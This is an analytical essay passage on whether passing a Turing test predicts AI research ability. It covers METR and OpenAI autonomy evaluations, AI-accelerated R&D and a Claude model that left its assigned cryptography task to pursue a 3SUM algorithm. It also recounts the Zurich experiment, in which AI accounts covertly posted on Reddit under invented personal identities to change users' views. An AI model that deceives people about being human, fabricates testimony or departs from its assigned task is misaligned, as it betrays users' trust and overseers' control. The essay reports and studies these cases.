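The research group AI Impacts has tested this idea by measuring how long AI took to cross the human range in particular tasks. Its *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in chess* (2020) starts in 1957, when a program played at about the level of a human beginner, with a rating of 800. It ends in 2006, when the program Rybka was rated 2902, higher than any human. An average player is rated about 1500, and if progress had been steady, computers would have taken about 33 years to get from that level to Rybka's.

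The table adds Grace's figures for Go and the group's results for English draughts, StarCraft, diabetic retinopathy (an eye disease that doctors diagnose from photographs) and ImageNet (a test of sorting pictures into categories).

| Task | Starting level | Final level | Time taken |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chess | Beginner (1957) | Better than any human (2006) | About 49 years |
| English draughts | Beginner (about 1956) | Better than any human (1994) | About 38 years |
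| Go | Beginner (by 1987) | Better than any human (2017) | More than 30 years |
| StarCraft | Beginner | High professional | About 20 years |
| Diabetic retinopathy | Just below expert | Expert | About 10 years |
| ImageNet | Untrained person (2012) | Trained person (2015) | 3 years |

ImageNet is the exception, but its human range may be too narrow. The "untrained" level is the median score of five people, and the "trained" level comes from one person who had studied the categories. Few people practise sorting pictures, so nobody knows how well a talented specialist would do.

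*Where The Falling Einstein Meets The Rising Mouse* (Slate Star Codex, 2017) found the data convincing overall and looked for ways to reconcile them with Yudkowsky's argument. Katja Grace, who leads AI Impacts, thinks the argument itself is flawed. In *Making or breaking a thinking machine* (2015), she imagines a yard of rocket cars that look alike, although some reach hundreds of miles per hour and others barely move. Someone building a first car might conclude that once it reached two miles per hour, it would soon match the fastest. But a slow rocket car may only have a broken fuel tank, which takes an afternoon to fix because somebody has already designed the rocket.

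In the same way, harmful mutations might make one person less intelligent than another even though both brains have the same design. Engineers who had built only the less intelligent mind wouldn't necessarily have the better design. Grace adds that a dead person's brain closely resembles a living one, but AI passed the level of a dead person long ago and didn't then quickly surpass living people. A reader objected that a dead brain lacks the electrical activity that matters most. Grace replied that this was the point, since brains that look alike can differ in important ways.

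AI Impacts' *The range of human intelligence* takes most of its examples from board games and acknowledges that general intelligence may behave differently.

Language models have crossed the range faster than chess programs did, at least on technical tests. General-Purpose AI Policy Lab's *Mapping AI Capabilities to Human Expertise on the Rosetta Stone* places groups of people and AI models on one scale. On its estimates, the best models passed average humans in December 2022, educated people without training in the field in February 2024, and experts in the field in May 2025. So the step from average to expert took about two and a half years. The scale puts top performers as far above the experts as the experts are above average humans, and the lab forecast that models would reach that level around October 2027. (The newest model in its data was GPT-5, and AI has since solved problems that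 the best mathematicians could not.)

These dates rest on very little data about people, since most of the human groups have only two to four scores each. When the lab included eight tests that are easy for people but hard for AI, average people ranked above experts, mainly because researchers had given the easy tests to ordinary people and the hard ones to experts. *A Four-Axis Bayesian Epoch Capabilities Index*, a later attempt with separate scales for different skills, handles this by assuming from the start that experts are at least as good as average people at everything.

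The evidence so far suggests that AI takes years, and in some tasks decades, to get from average to expert, rather than the few months Minsky predicted. Yudkowsky has since agreed that he underestimated the distance. But people did nearly all the research behind these advances, so the figures reflect how fast human engineers made them. Progress could be much faster once machines do the research themselves. Until a machine can contribute to that research, human engineers have to improve it, and the historical record is the best guide to how long they will take.

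### Which premise a pass supports

Passing a Turing test supports only the equivalence premise, that there will be a system at least as intelligent as an average human. Chalmers measures intelligence for this purpose entirely by behaviour, so a good conversation counts as evidence, but it is incomplete because a few minutes of small talk draw on only some of an average person's abilities.

Passing a Turing test gives no support to the extension premise, which depends on how people built the machine, something interrogators don't see. Eugene Goostman and GPT-4.5 both fooled people in conversation, but nobody could have turned Goostman into a researcher by writing more replies for its persona, a Ukrainian boy. Developers could improve on GPT-4.5 by training another model with a better version of the same method. They knew this from how they had made GPT-4.5, and would have known it even if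 the model had failed the test.

Passing the test also doesn't support the amplification premise, which concerns what happens once a machine is more intelligent than any human. A machine that revealed such intelligence would probably fail the test, and GPT-4.5's persona would have hidden any ability to design its successor.

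## What AI could do in research when it passed, and afterwards

If any model that could pass for a human could also do research, GPT-4.5 should have been a capable researcher by March 2025, when Jones and Bergen released their first results. OpenAI had tested it on research work a few weeks earlier.

### GPT-4.5 and its rivals in early 2025

OpenAI (2025) published the results in GPT-4.5's system card, the safety report that accompanies a new model. The company rated GPT-4.5 "low" for autonomy, a category that covers escaping the developer's control, acquiring resources and improving itself. GPT-4.5 was OpenAI's largest language model, but the company said it was not a frontier model. On most of the tests it did worse than o1 and o3-mini, which are reasoning models that work through a problem at length before answering, and worse than deep research, an OpenAI agent built on a reasoning model.

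The table compares GPT-4.5 with deep research on some of the tests.

| Test | GPT-4.5 | Deep research |
|---|---|---|
| Coding questions from OpenAI's job interviews | 79% | 79% |
| Data-science competitions (at least a bronze medal) | 11% | 11% |
| Fixing reported problems in real software | 38% | About 68% |
| Longer computer tasks, such as setting up a server | 40% | 78% |
| Freelance programming jobs | 20% | About 46% |
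| Getting another model to say a secret word | 72% | 24% |

The tie on interview questions is weak evidence of how the models compare at research. OpenAI points out that such questions take about an hour, while a real machine-learning project takes from a month to more than a year. On a test closer to the job, which asked models to reproduce code changes made by OpenAI's own staff, deep research scored 35 percentage points higher.

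GPT-4.5 did best at the secret-word game, in which one model chats with another and tries to make it say a codeword without arousing suspicion. GPT-4o played the human target, so the score doesn't measure how well GPT-4.5 could steer real people. Still, OpenAI's best model at steering a conversation was behind its reasoning models on technical work, which fits the San Diego results. The gap was even wider in mathematics. OpenAI's launch announcement reported scores of about 37% for GPT-4.5 and 87% for o3-mini on the 2024 AIME, a qualifying exam for the United States mathematical olympiad.

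GPT-4.5 was much better at programming than the average person, though. It completed freelance jobs worth $41,625, and most adults couldn't have done any of them. The teenage persona hid this ability, which was still well below that of OpenAI's own engineers.

The nonprofit METR, which tests what AI systems can do on their own, tried an early version of GPT-4.5 for a week. It placed the model between GPT-4o and o1 on general autonomy and on RE-Bench, a set of AI research problems. METR also estimated GPT-4.5's "time horizon" at about 30 minutes, meaning that the model succeeds half the time on tasks that take people that long.

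Llama 3.1 405B, the other model that passed, was older. Meta released it in July 2024, before the first reasoning models, and it scored about the same as GPT-4o in Meta's own tests. There is no reason to think it was better at research than GPT-4.5.

Better tools or prompts might have raised all these scores, but the reasoning models were tested under the same limitations and still did better. So in early 2025, OpenAI would have chosen a different model to do its research than the one that most often passed for a person.

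### Longer tasks and better choices

In April 2025 OpenAI released its next reasoning models, o3 and o4-mini, which it had trained by reinforcement learning, a method that rewards a model for successful attempts. OpenAI judged that neither reached its "High" threshold for AI self-improvement. GPT-5 followed in August and later became the second OpenAI model to pass a Turing test, the fifteen-minute one in San Diego. METR thought that even somewhat improved versions of GPT-5 were unlikely to create risks by automating AI research.

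In November 2025, METR estimated a time horizon of 2 hours 42 minutes for GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, OpenAI's programming model, with an uncertainty range of 75 minutes to almost six hours. Taken at face value, the horizon had grown more than fivefold in under nine months since GPT-4.5, doubling about every three and a half months. Starting from GPT-4.5 slightly overstates the growth, because it was behind the best models of its day. But the forum post *METR Time Horizons* reports the same doubling time from METR's own analysis of recent models, down from seven months in METR's original estimate.

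A time horizon measures the length of the tasks a model can finish when someone else sets them, but a researcher also has to decide what to do next. Anthropic tested Claude on this at difficult moments in real research sessions, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code*. Claude's choice of next step matched the human researcher's judgement 51% of the time in November 2025 and 64% by April 2026.

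### An algorithm that specialists had missed

By the autumn of 2026, AI had solved research problems that specialists had failed to solve for decades. One example concerns two textbook problems in computer science. The first, 3SUM, is to determine whether any three numbers in a list add up to zero. The second, all-pairs shortest paths (APSP), is to find the shortest route between every two points in a network. The standard methods take about *n*<sup>2</sup> steps for a list of *n* numbers and about *n*<sup>3</sup> steps for a network of *n* points.

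Researchers had found only slightly faster methods, and many assumed that nobody could lower the exponents. They used this assumption to argue that other problems were hard. If a fast method for a problem would lead to a fast method for 3SUM, then that problem presumably had no fast method either.

Alman and Vassilevska Williams (2026), in *Truly Subquadratic 3SUM and Truly Subcubic APSP*, refuted the assumption by lowering the exponents to 1.9992 and 2.9995. This has no practical use yet. For a list of a million numbers,

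$$\frac{n^2}{n^{1.9992}} = n^{0.0008} \approx 1.01,$$

so the new method would save about 1% of the steps, and its enormous fixed costs would swamp the saving. Even without those costs, halving the number of steps would require a list of about 10<sup>376</sup> numbers. The result matters for theory, because many other problems now have faster algorithms too, and others have lost the main evidence that they were hard.

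Earlier researchers had shown how to turn both problems into a question about multiplying two matrices (grids of numbers), one tall and thin and the other short and wide. The product is a huge grid, but the answer depends on only a small share of its entries. Calculating the whole grid takes too long, and so does calculating the useful entries one by one.

The new algorithm starts from a method that Don Coppersmith published in 1982, which splits the multiplication into smaller ones, splits those again, and so on, forming a tree. The new idea is to skip every branch that contributes nothing to a useful entry. This saves work because the useful entries share most of their branches in Coppersmith's method. Without that overlap, a large set of entries could need nearly every branch. The proof consists largely of counting how many branches remain. Alman and Vassilevska Williams had themselves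 tried to trim other multiplication methods in a similar way, without success.

Claude found the algorithm. An Anthropic employee had asked an internal research model to work on open problems in theoretical cryptography. One task was to verify and improve some constructions whose security relied on a related problem being hard. The model instead found a faster way to solve that problem, first for typical cases and then for all cases. It produced 16 million tokens of output with no human input during the session.

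Anthropic shared the algorithm with Alman and Vassilevska Williams in September 2026. They worked to understand it, then simplified and strengthened it, and replaced one of the model's steps with known results. They also made a version that can look up a single entry on request, and worked out the algorithm's consequences for other problems. They used Claude to help with the writing and check details. An Anthropic model then verified the main results in Lean, a program that checks every step of a proof. *A simplified proof of polynomial improvements for 3SUM and APSP* (2026) followed the same month.

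On this problem, the model met the gifted-human standard and probably exceeded it, since two leading specialists had tried something similar and failed. It also strayed from its assignment to pursue a more important result. But finding the algorithm was only part of the research. A person chose the general area, and two experts decided which consequences were worth working out and how to explain them.

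Alman and Vassilevska Williams describe only the session that succeeded, so the model's success rate is unknown. A low rate matters less in mathematics than in other fields, because a program like Lean can reject incorrect proofs with little effort.

### Choosing experiments

Progress in AI research depends more on experiments than on proofs, so it requires skill in choosing which experiments to run. *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) tested this skill separately from programming. The model under test reads a problem, such as how best to select training data, and describes an experiment in words. A second AI system, the same one for every participant, writes the code, runs the experiment and reports the result. The model then plans its next experiment. It can use up to forty hours of computing on a single H100, a powerful AI chip.

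Jaffe and Sherburn also recruited 24 human experts, who had recently worked at places such as OpenAI, Google DeepMind and the University of Oxford. At least two experts attempted each of the eight tasks under the same limits, without AI help in designing experiments. The best human attempt at each task became the standard.

The main score compares how much computing a model and the expert need to reach the same result. Claude Opus 5.5, the best model, scored 2.3, so it typically needed about 17 hours to get as far as the best expert did in 40. An attempt cost $282 on average, compared with $9,123 for an expert, including salary.

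OpenAI's o1 scored 0.07, so the best expert could match o1's forty hours of work in under three. GPT-4.5 did worse than o1 on METR's research problems, so it would probably have scored lower than 0.07. By this measure, the best AI went from far below an expert to somewhat above one in less than two years.

Opus 5.5's score is uncertain, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.15 to 4.37, mainly because there were so few tasks, one of which it refused. The tasks were also tidier than real research, since each came with a quick and reliable way to score a solution. When Jaffe and Sherburn withheld the scoring method on four tasks, Claude Opus 5.0's score fell from 1.12 to 0.54. A drop is what one would expect, but this one could be due to chance, and no experts tried the harder version. The tasks also didn't require choosing a problem worth solving, which may be the most important part of research.

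The models were not very inventive. Jaffe and Sherburn had an AI system classify 540 of the models' solutions, and none contained a component new to the literature. Most tuned a known method or combined several. But none of the experts' solutions contained a new component either, so inventiveness didn't distinguish the models from good researchers on these tasks. Forty hours on one chip may be too little for anyone to invent much.

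The best experts were better at judging whether a result was real. They first measured how much scores varied by chance, and later ignored any improvement smaller than that. Claude Fable 5.1, another of the stronger models, rarely repeated an experiment to check its result.

The best models now reach a good solution much sooner than they used to, but their final solutions are improving no faster than before. Their efficiency score doubled about every 14 months until December 2025 and has doubled every three months since. The quality of their final solutions, regardless of how much computing they used, doubled about every 15 months throughout.

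### How much faster AI research is going

A model that does well on research tasks won't necessarily speed up a company's research, because people may still have to wait for computers, for data or for each other. Measuring the speed-up requires looking inside a company.

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) is the most thorough attempt by outsiders to measure this acceleration. METR staff spent eleven weeks at Anthropic, interviewed about fifteen employees and studied internal data, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). They relied mainly on Anthropic's version of Epoch AI's capability index. Anthropic's models gained points on this index 1.9 times as fast from October 2025 onward as they had between March 2024 and then. METR concluded that progress on well-specified tasks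 was about twice as fast as before, but said it wouldn't be surprised by a figure of 1.3 or 3.

Progress can speed up because a company buys more chips or hires more people, not only because it uses AI. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR is confident that faster growth in computing for training doesn't explain the current acceleration. METR tentatively guesses that AI accounts for about 80% of it. If progress is twice as fast and AI supplies 80% of the extra speed, AI alone would have made progress about 1.8 times as fast. METR thinks other causes mattered more in late 2025, when the acceleration began.

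The estimate also depends on the method. Reasonable analyses give anything from 1.1 to 2.9, and including other developers' models lowers it to 1.4. METR says the lower figure may arise because Anthropic's earlier scores were too low, or because its models are less tuned to benchmarks than its competitors' are.

Outsiders can't check much of the reasoning because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. Anthropic said this evidence could help other developers move faster.

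Anthropic's assessment was more cautious at first. According to Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns* (2026), the company said in August that AI had made its research significantly faster, but that it didn't yet believe the pace had doubled. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the models of mid-July posed little risk of catastrophe, but found it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold.

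Under Anthropic's safety policy, AI has "dramatically accelerated" progress if the company observes or expects progress at twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much, and AI is a plausible cause. In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Cotra (2026) concluded from METR's figures that Anthropic had already met this threshold. (Cotra works at METR but didn't take part in the assessment.) Earlier that week, Anthropic had said in a securities filing only that it "may imminently meet" the threshold.

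METR saw no bottleneck that would stop the acceleration from continuing, which Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, treats as one of its most important findings. Mowshowitz and Cotra both point out that extending the trend would lead to runaway self-improvement or superintelligence within about a year, but both call that extrapolation naive. The trend is also based on only one year of data from one company.

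AI's share of the work is a poor guide to how much faster the work is going. Benzinga reports that by August, Claude was writing a "large majority" of the code that Anthropic added to its production software, but writing code is only part of research.

Suppose that writing code used to take up 30% of researchers' time, and that Claude did all of it instantly while everything else took as long as before. The whole would then take 70% of the original time, and research would go

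$$\frac{1}{0.70} \approx 1.43$$

times as fast. A doubling would also require Claude to speed up the rest of the work, such as planning experiments, which it may well do. On the other hand, some of the code that Claude writes may be code that nobody would have bothered to write without it. In that case, its share could grow a lot while overall progress hardly changed.

Asking employees how much faster AI makes them doesn't work well, though it would be simpler than any of this. When Anthropic relied partly on a staff survey in an earlier risk report, METR (2026) found that the survey provided little evidence, partly because few people took part and people are bad at judging how much AI speeds them up.

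### What the nineteen months between can show

The new algorithm for 3SUM and the TasteVal scores came about nineteen months after the first San Diego results. The acceleration that METR measured at Anthropic happened in the same period. These dates are consistent with two readings. An enthusiast could take them as support for the forecast that a machine that passes will soon speed up its own development, if nineteen months counts as "soon". A sceptic could reply that the ability came much later and from something else, so the pass was irrelevant.

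The sceptic is at least partly right about where the ability came from. OpenAI says it improves its models in two ways. Training them on more text produced GPT-4.5, and teaching them to reason before they answer produced o1 and its successors. Reasoning already had an advantage on technical problems when GPT-4.5 came out, as the smaller, cheaper o3-mini beat GPT-4.5 on OpenAI's interview coding questions.

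Jaffe and Sherburn showed the effect within a single model by running Opus 5.0 with different amounts of thinking. Its efficiency score rose as it thought more. In the most extreme version, the model had to keep thinking while an experiment ran, and it began to predict results in advance and to write down when it would abandon an experiment. More computing power and better tools also contributed to the progress since GPT-4.5. If METR is right, so did AI's own help with research, but nobody has measured how much each factor added.

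Whatever let GPT-4.5 pass may still have been necessary for the later results, even if it was far from sufficient. A model that does research has to follow instructions, make sense of what it reads and remember what it said earlier. GPT-4.5 needed all of these skills to pass, and reasoning training starts with a language model that already has most of them. Similarly, children learn algebra years after they learn to talk, and from different lessons, but they would find algebra very hard to learn without language.

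The pass and the research results may also both have come from developers making language models more capable in general, with conversation coming first because it was easier than research. If so, the pass didn't cause the research results, but it could still have helped predict them.

Comparisons that hold more things constant are better evidence than the dates. For example, the persona prompt doubled GPT-4.5's win rate but can't have added to its scientific knowledge.

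In the fifteen-minute games in San Diego, GPT-5 did barely better than Llama 3.1 405B with the same persona, although GPT-5 was a year newer and far stronger at mathematics and programming. ELIZA did much worse than either. Results from only three machines are weak evidence, but they suggest that a model needs a certain level of ability to pass, and that above that level its win rate is a very poor guide to how good a researcher it is.

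To test properly whether success in a Turing test predicts research ability, researchers would need to give many models the same persona in conversation and the same research problems. If the models with higher win rates also did better research, researchers would still need to check whether the win rate predicted anything about research ability that an ordinary capability score didn't. Until then, direct measurements of research ability are a much better guide to what a model can do.

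## What changes when people cannot tell they are talking to a machine

The LessWrong commenter wanted to test machines against average people because they thought the ability to fool such people was the lowest level at which a chatbot would transform how people deal with each other. This claim doesn't depend on whether the machine is intelligent or could do research. If it is right, chatbots should have had little effect on social life until they could fool ordinary people, and a large effect afterwards.

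### The secret experiment on Reddit

Between November 2024 and March 2025, researchers at the University of Zurich secretly ran AI accounts on r/ChangeMyView, a Reddit forum with almost four million users. People post an opinion and invite others to argue against it. If a reply makes the poster reconsider, the poster awards it a "delta". The researchers have stayed anonymous, but they described their work in a short abstract, *Can AI Change Your View?* (2025).

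The researchers randomly assigned each post to one of three conditions. In the generic condition, language models saw only the post. In the personalised condition, they also received the poster's gender, age, ethnicity, location and politics, which another model had guessed from the poster's last 100 posts and comments. In the "community aligned" condition, the reply came from a version of GPT-4o trained further on comments that had earned deltas. For every post, the system wrote sixteen drafts, and another model chose the best in a knockout tournament. A researcher checked the comments for harmful content, and an account posted the winning draft after a delay of at least ten minutes.

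The table shows how often the replies earned a delta. The last column compares each condition with individual users who had posted at least 30 comments in the year before.

| Condition | Replies that earned a delta | 95% confidence interval | Share of regular users it beat |
|---|---|---|---|
| Personalised | 18% | 13–25% | 99.4% |
| Generic | 17% | 12–23% | 98.7% |
| Community aligned | 9% | 5–14% | 88.9% |
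| Human users | 3% | 2–3% | |

Sources disagree about the number of comments. 404 Media's *Researchers Secretly Ran a Massive, Unauthorized AI Persuasion Experiment on Reddit Users* gives more than 1,700. *How Far Did They Go?* (Jaidka and Ahmed, 2026) reports 1,532, from 33 accounts, in the archive that the moderators later released. The researchers' abstract mentions 1,061 posts, perhaps because they wrote it while the experiment was still running.

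The persuasion rates come from an even smaller set of posts. The researchers dropped every post that its author later deleted, which left 478, or about 160 per condition if the groups were equal. At the reported rates, the comments on those posts earned roughly 70 deltas in total. Human commenters would have earned about 13 on the same number of posts. Losing more than half of the posts is a serious weakness, since people who delete a post may differ from people who leave it up. But even if none of the deleted posts had produced a delta, the rate over all 1,061 would be about 6.6%, more than double the human rate.

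The University of Melbourne's *We can't tell if we're being persuaded by a person* criticizes the researchers for not controlling for bots, trolls or the forum's reward system. Some of the posters may have been machines. A delta also records only what someone typed that day, and nobody checked whether the posters still held the new opinion a month later.

Guessing the poster's personal details made almost no difference, at 18% against 17%. *AI can change political opinions* (Petrova, 2025) describes two larger studies with similar results, in which chatbots changed people's political views by piling up facts, some of them false, rather than by tailoring their arguments. The model trained on the forum's own successful comments did worst of the three, though it presumably sounded most like a regular. Blending in therefore probably wasn't what made the other replies persuasive.

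### What the secrecy contributed

According to the abstract, no user voiced a suspicion that an AI had written the comments. This is a much weaker result than passing a Turing test, because nobody had asked the users to look for a machine and each of them usually saw a single polished comment. One of the models was GPT-4o, which lost most of its games in San Diego when it had no persona. So machines could already go unnoticed among people who suspected nothing, whether or not they could have passed as human under questioning.

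The experiment can't show whether the deception made the replies more persuasive, because it had no condition in which the accounts admitted to being AI. Other research suggests that admitting it might not have made them much less persuasive. *The Impact of Generative AI on Social Media* (2025) cites a paper by Gallegos and colleagues whose title gives its finding, "Labeling messages as AI-generated does not reduce their persuasive effects". Walsh (2025), in *AI Writes Persuasive Political Messages. Could They Change Your Mind?*, reports on Stanford research suggesting that people may even find an argument more credible from an AI than from a person they would have tuned out.

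That makes sense for arguments, which readers can assess for themselves, but many of the Zurich comments relied on personal testimony. One account wrote as a male survivor of statutory rape, another "as a Black man" critical of Black Lives Matter. A third claimed to work at a domestic violence shelter and to have "seen firsthand" the harm caused by a certain way of talking about men and women. If that last comment were labeled as machine-written, it would lose most of its force, since a machine has never worked at a shelter.

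Jaidka and Ahmed had a language model classify all 1,532 archived comments and checked a sample of its labels. They found that 657 comments (42.9%) claimed an identity in the first person, such as a profession, an ethnicity or an experience. None of these claims could be true of the account that made it. Only 3.9% of comments mentioned formal credentials, so the accounts mostly posed as people who had lived through something and seldom as experts. The classifier may have made mistakes, and the archive doesn't record which model or condition produced each comment. They didn't test whether comments with invented identities changed more minds than the others.

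Two readers of Retraction Watch's *Experiment using AI-generated posts on Reddit draws fire for ethics concerns* (2025) disagreed about whether it matters who wrote a comment. One thought it didn't, because a comment's effect comes from its words. The other was willing to be persuaded online only by real people, and asked whether an AI's "single Black parent" reflected actual single Black parents or a remix of stereotypes. The first reader is roughly right about arguments, but the second is closer to right about testimony, because its value depends on whether the writer had the experience described.

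The archived comments are spread over 1,515 threads, almost exactly one per thread, so the experiment also did not test what may be the most powerful use of fake accounts, making one opinion look like the opinion of many people. Ten accounts that agree in one thread might sway a reader who would have dismissed any one of them, but this too works only if the reader takes them for ten people.

### The objections and the fate of the paper

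The researchers told the forum's moderators about the experiment on 17 March 2025, after it had ended, and the moderators told the users on 26 April. The main objection was that nobody had consented. The forum bans undisclosed AI comments, and its moderators regularly help researchers who ask first. According to 404 Media's *Reddit Issuing 'Formal Legal Demands' Against Researchers Who Conducted Secret AI Experiment*, the researchers even told the model, in a prompt for guessing posters' personal details, that the users had "provided informed consent". In a statement quoted by Search Engine Journal, the moderators also said that the ethics committee had approved arguments based on values, and that the researchers switched to personalised ones without consulting it again.

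The researchers apologised for breaking the rules but argued that the subject's importance justified it and that disclosure would have made the study unfeasible. But Retraction Watch notes that OpenAI had studied persuasion without posting to the forum, by testing its models on a downloaded copy of the discussions. That method avoids deception but can't show whether the original posters would have changed their minds.

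Sarah Gilbert, who directs a research lab on online communities at Cornell University, objected to the effect on the forum. She asked whether people would still trust that they weren't talking to bots, and whether the forum could do its job if they didn't. This harm doesn't depend on how persuasive the comments were, and it affects even users who never saw one.

The university gave the lead researcher a formal warning but at first defended the project, telling the moderators that the risks were minimal and that suppressing publication would be out of proportion to the value of the findings. Its ethics committee had advised the team to justify the approach better, inform participants as much as possible and follow the platform's rules, but such advice isn't binding. Reddit banned the accounts and announced legal demands. Research Live's *Researchers used Reddit to conduct undisclosed AI-based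 study* reports that the researchers decided within days not to publish and told the forum they had permanently stopped using the data. The abstract is therefore the only account of the results, and it lacks the detail needed to check the persuasion rates fully.

### Dennett's counterfeit people

The philosopher Daniel Dennett had warned about this kind of harm two years earlier in *The Problem with Counterfeit People* (2023), an essay for The Atlantic that compared AI systems that pass for human to forged money. Daily Nous' *Dennett on AI* quotes him calling them "the most dangerous artifacts in human history" and urging governments to outlaw them before it is too late. The superlative is hard to defend given nuclear weapons, but the comparison with money explains Gilbert's worry well.

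Machines that pass as people make everyone warier of real people, just as forged banknotes make everyone warier of real ones. This harms even people who never talk to a machine. Suppose that twenty people on a forum truthfully describe working at a shelter. If someone uses a machine to add twenty invented shelter workers that nobody can tell from the real ones, any such story has only a 50% chance of being true, and the real workers lose half of their credibility.

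The blog Philosophical Disquisitions sets out the analogy as an argument. Counterfeiting money deserves severe punishment because it undermines social trust, counterfeit people are like counterfeit money in the ways that matter, and so making them deserves severe punishment too. The blog adds that this isn't the centre of Dennett's case. He also worried about democracy, which depends on the informed consent of the governed. He thought counterfeit people would distract and confuse us and exploit our fears, and that the companies and governments behind them would control us by controlling our attention.

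Of the two harms in Dennett's case, only the loss of trust between strangers requires a machine that people mistake for a person. A machine can control someone's attention as long as they want to keep talking to it, even if it is labeled as an AI on every screen. A law against passing machines off as people would therefore address the first harm but do almost nothing about the second.

### Standing in for a person

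Jones and Bergen also use Dennett's phrase. They say the Turing test fundamentally measures "substitutability", or whether a machine can stand in for a real person without the other party noticing. They think a machine that can do this could take over the parts of jobs that consist of short conversations, and could replace strangers, friends, colleagues and romantic partners. Time spent with it might displace real relationships and give its owners influence over what people think. They expect the worst harms where people don't know they are dealing with an AI.

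Most of the economic effects of machines replacing people, however, don't depend on the replacement going unnoticed. Ticket machines replaced many ticket clerks even though passengers knew they were using machines. A company that puts a chatbot on its help line cares whether the chatbot solves customers' problems, and it can tell customers that they are talking to a chatbot. A chatbot's win rate in a Turing test is weak evidence of how well it would solve those problems.

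A fraudster has to fool the victim, but because messages are almost free to send, a bot can be useful for fraud even if it cannot fool the average person. In UC San Diego's account of the research, Bergen says that lots of people would like to use bots to get others to share their social security numbers, vote for a party or buy a product. A bot that wrote to a million people and fooled one in a thousand would have a thousand victims, though it would fail any version of the Turing test with that success rate.

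### Companions that nobody mistakes for people

The strongest evidence against the commenter's threshold comes from people who know they are talking to a machine. In November 2026 the polling company Gallup published a survey of more than 16,000 people aged 15 to 22 in 16 countries. *Massive New Study Shows How Young People Feel About AI Companions* (Gault, 2026) reports that 82% had used AI to look things up, 68% had asked it for advice, and 33% had used it as a companion.

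The 33% of young people who told Gallup that they used AI for company knew it was an AI. Someone whose online friend was secretly a chatbot would have reported an online friend, so the survey measured only the use of AI that people knew about.

Other surveys give similar figures. Crossmap News' *Global study finds a third of young people have an AI companion* (2026) describes a survey in 11 countries by the youth organisation Young Life. More than a third of the young people surveyed had an AI companion, and most of those said they could open up to it more easily than to certain friends or family members. In Reuters' *Young Europeans turn to AI chatbots for emotional support, survey shows* (2026), 51% of the young people surveyed said it was easy to discuss mental health and personal matters with a chatbot, compared with 37% for psychologists. Some of them may prefer a listener that isn't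 a person, in which case a chatbot that passed for human would suit them less well.

Companionship also does not require software built to seem human. The Imagining the Digital Future Center (2026), at Elon University, found that 27% of American adults who use the internet interact socially with general chatbots such as ChatGPT, Gemini, Claude and Copilot. Without a persona, GPT-4o, which once ran ChatGPT, did no better than ELIZA at passing as human in the San Diego tests.

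The size of the social effects is a separate question from how many people use the chatbots. Around 93% of Gallup's respondents had at least one strong in-person friendship. Even if everyone in the other 7% used an AI companion, at least 26 of every 33 companion users would still have such a friend, so most of them can't be using the AI as a replacement for having any friends. In Elon University's *Imagining the Digital Future Center reports on ‘The Rise of AI Companions’*, 11% of companion users said they would rather talk to the AI than to friends or family. That is about 3% of American adults online, but still millions of people.

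The young people in Gallup's survey who used AI as a friend were lonelier than the others, but the survey can't show whether loneliness led them to the AI or the other way round. *How Does Turning to AI for Companionship Predict Loneliness and Vice Versa?* (2026) gives better evidence because it tracked the same people over time, following more than 2,000 adults in four Western countries for a year. The Star's *Lonely?* (2026) sums up that research's answer to whether talking to a chatbot makes people less lonely as "a pretty clear no". AI may also matter less than other things in young people's lives. *New youth study points beyond phones in New York’s mental health debate* (2026) reports on an international study that linked their wellbeing more strongly to safety at home, money and supportive relationships than to online habits.

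The surveys show that a social change is widespread, but not how deep it is. This still counts against the commenter's claim about when chatbots would start to change how people deal with each other. A third of young people now have a new kind of companion, and they didn't need to be fooled into thinking it was human.

### Which effects need deception

Some effects of chatbots don't depend on fooling people. If every message from a machine carried a label that nobody could remove, people would still turn to chatbots for companionship and advice much as they do now, and would still lose jobs to them. Companies would keep whatever influence they have over the people who confide in their products. Machines' arguments would probably still persuade people too, if Gallegos and colleagues are right.

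If people could always tell when they were talking to a machine, the invented shelter worker would disappear, along with the ten accounts that pretend to be ten people and the fraudster's bot that poses as a relative or a bank clerk. People would also have no reason to wonder whether a stranger was real. Jones and Bergen had these effects of deception in mind when they spoke of the worst harms, and they may well be right about how bad they are. But most of these effects began before machines could pass a Turing test, because victims of deception are rarely on their guard.

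A Reddit user who doubted an account could once have asked it a few questions and had a good chance of finding out whether it was a machine. The San Diego interrogators also asked questions, but against the best models they did no better than chance. Once machines can pass the test, ordinary people can no longer protect themselves by paying attention, and somebody else has to do the checking. Marketplace's *Controversial Reddit AI study raises wider ethical concerns* (2025) reports that after the Zurich experiment, Reddit said it was increasing its efforts to verify that its users are human. But people discuss abuse and illness on the site under false names, and proving that they are real may require them to reveal who they are.
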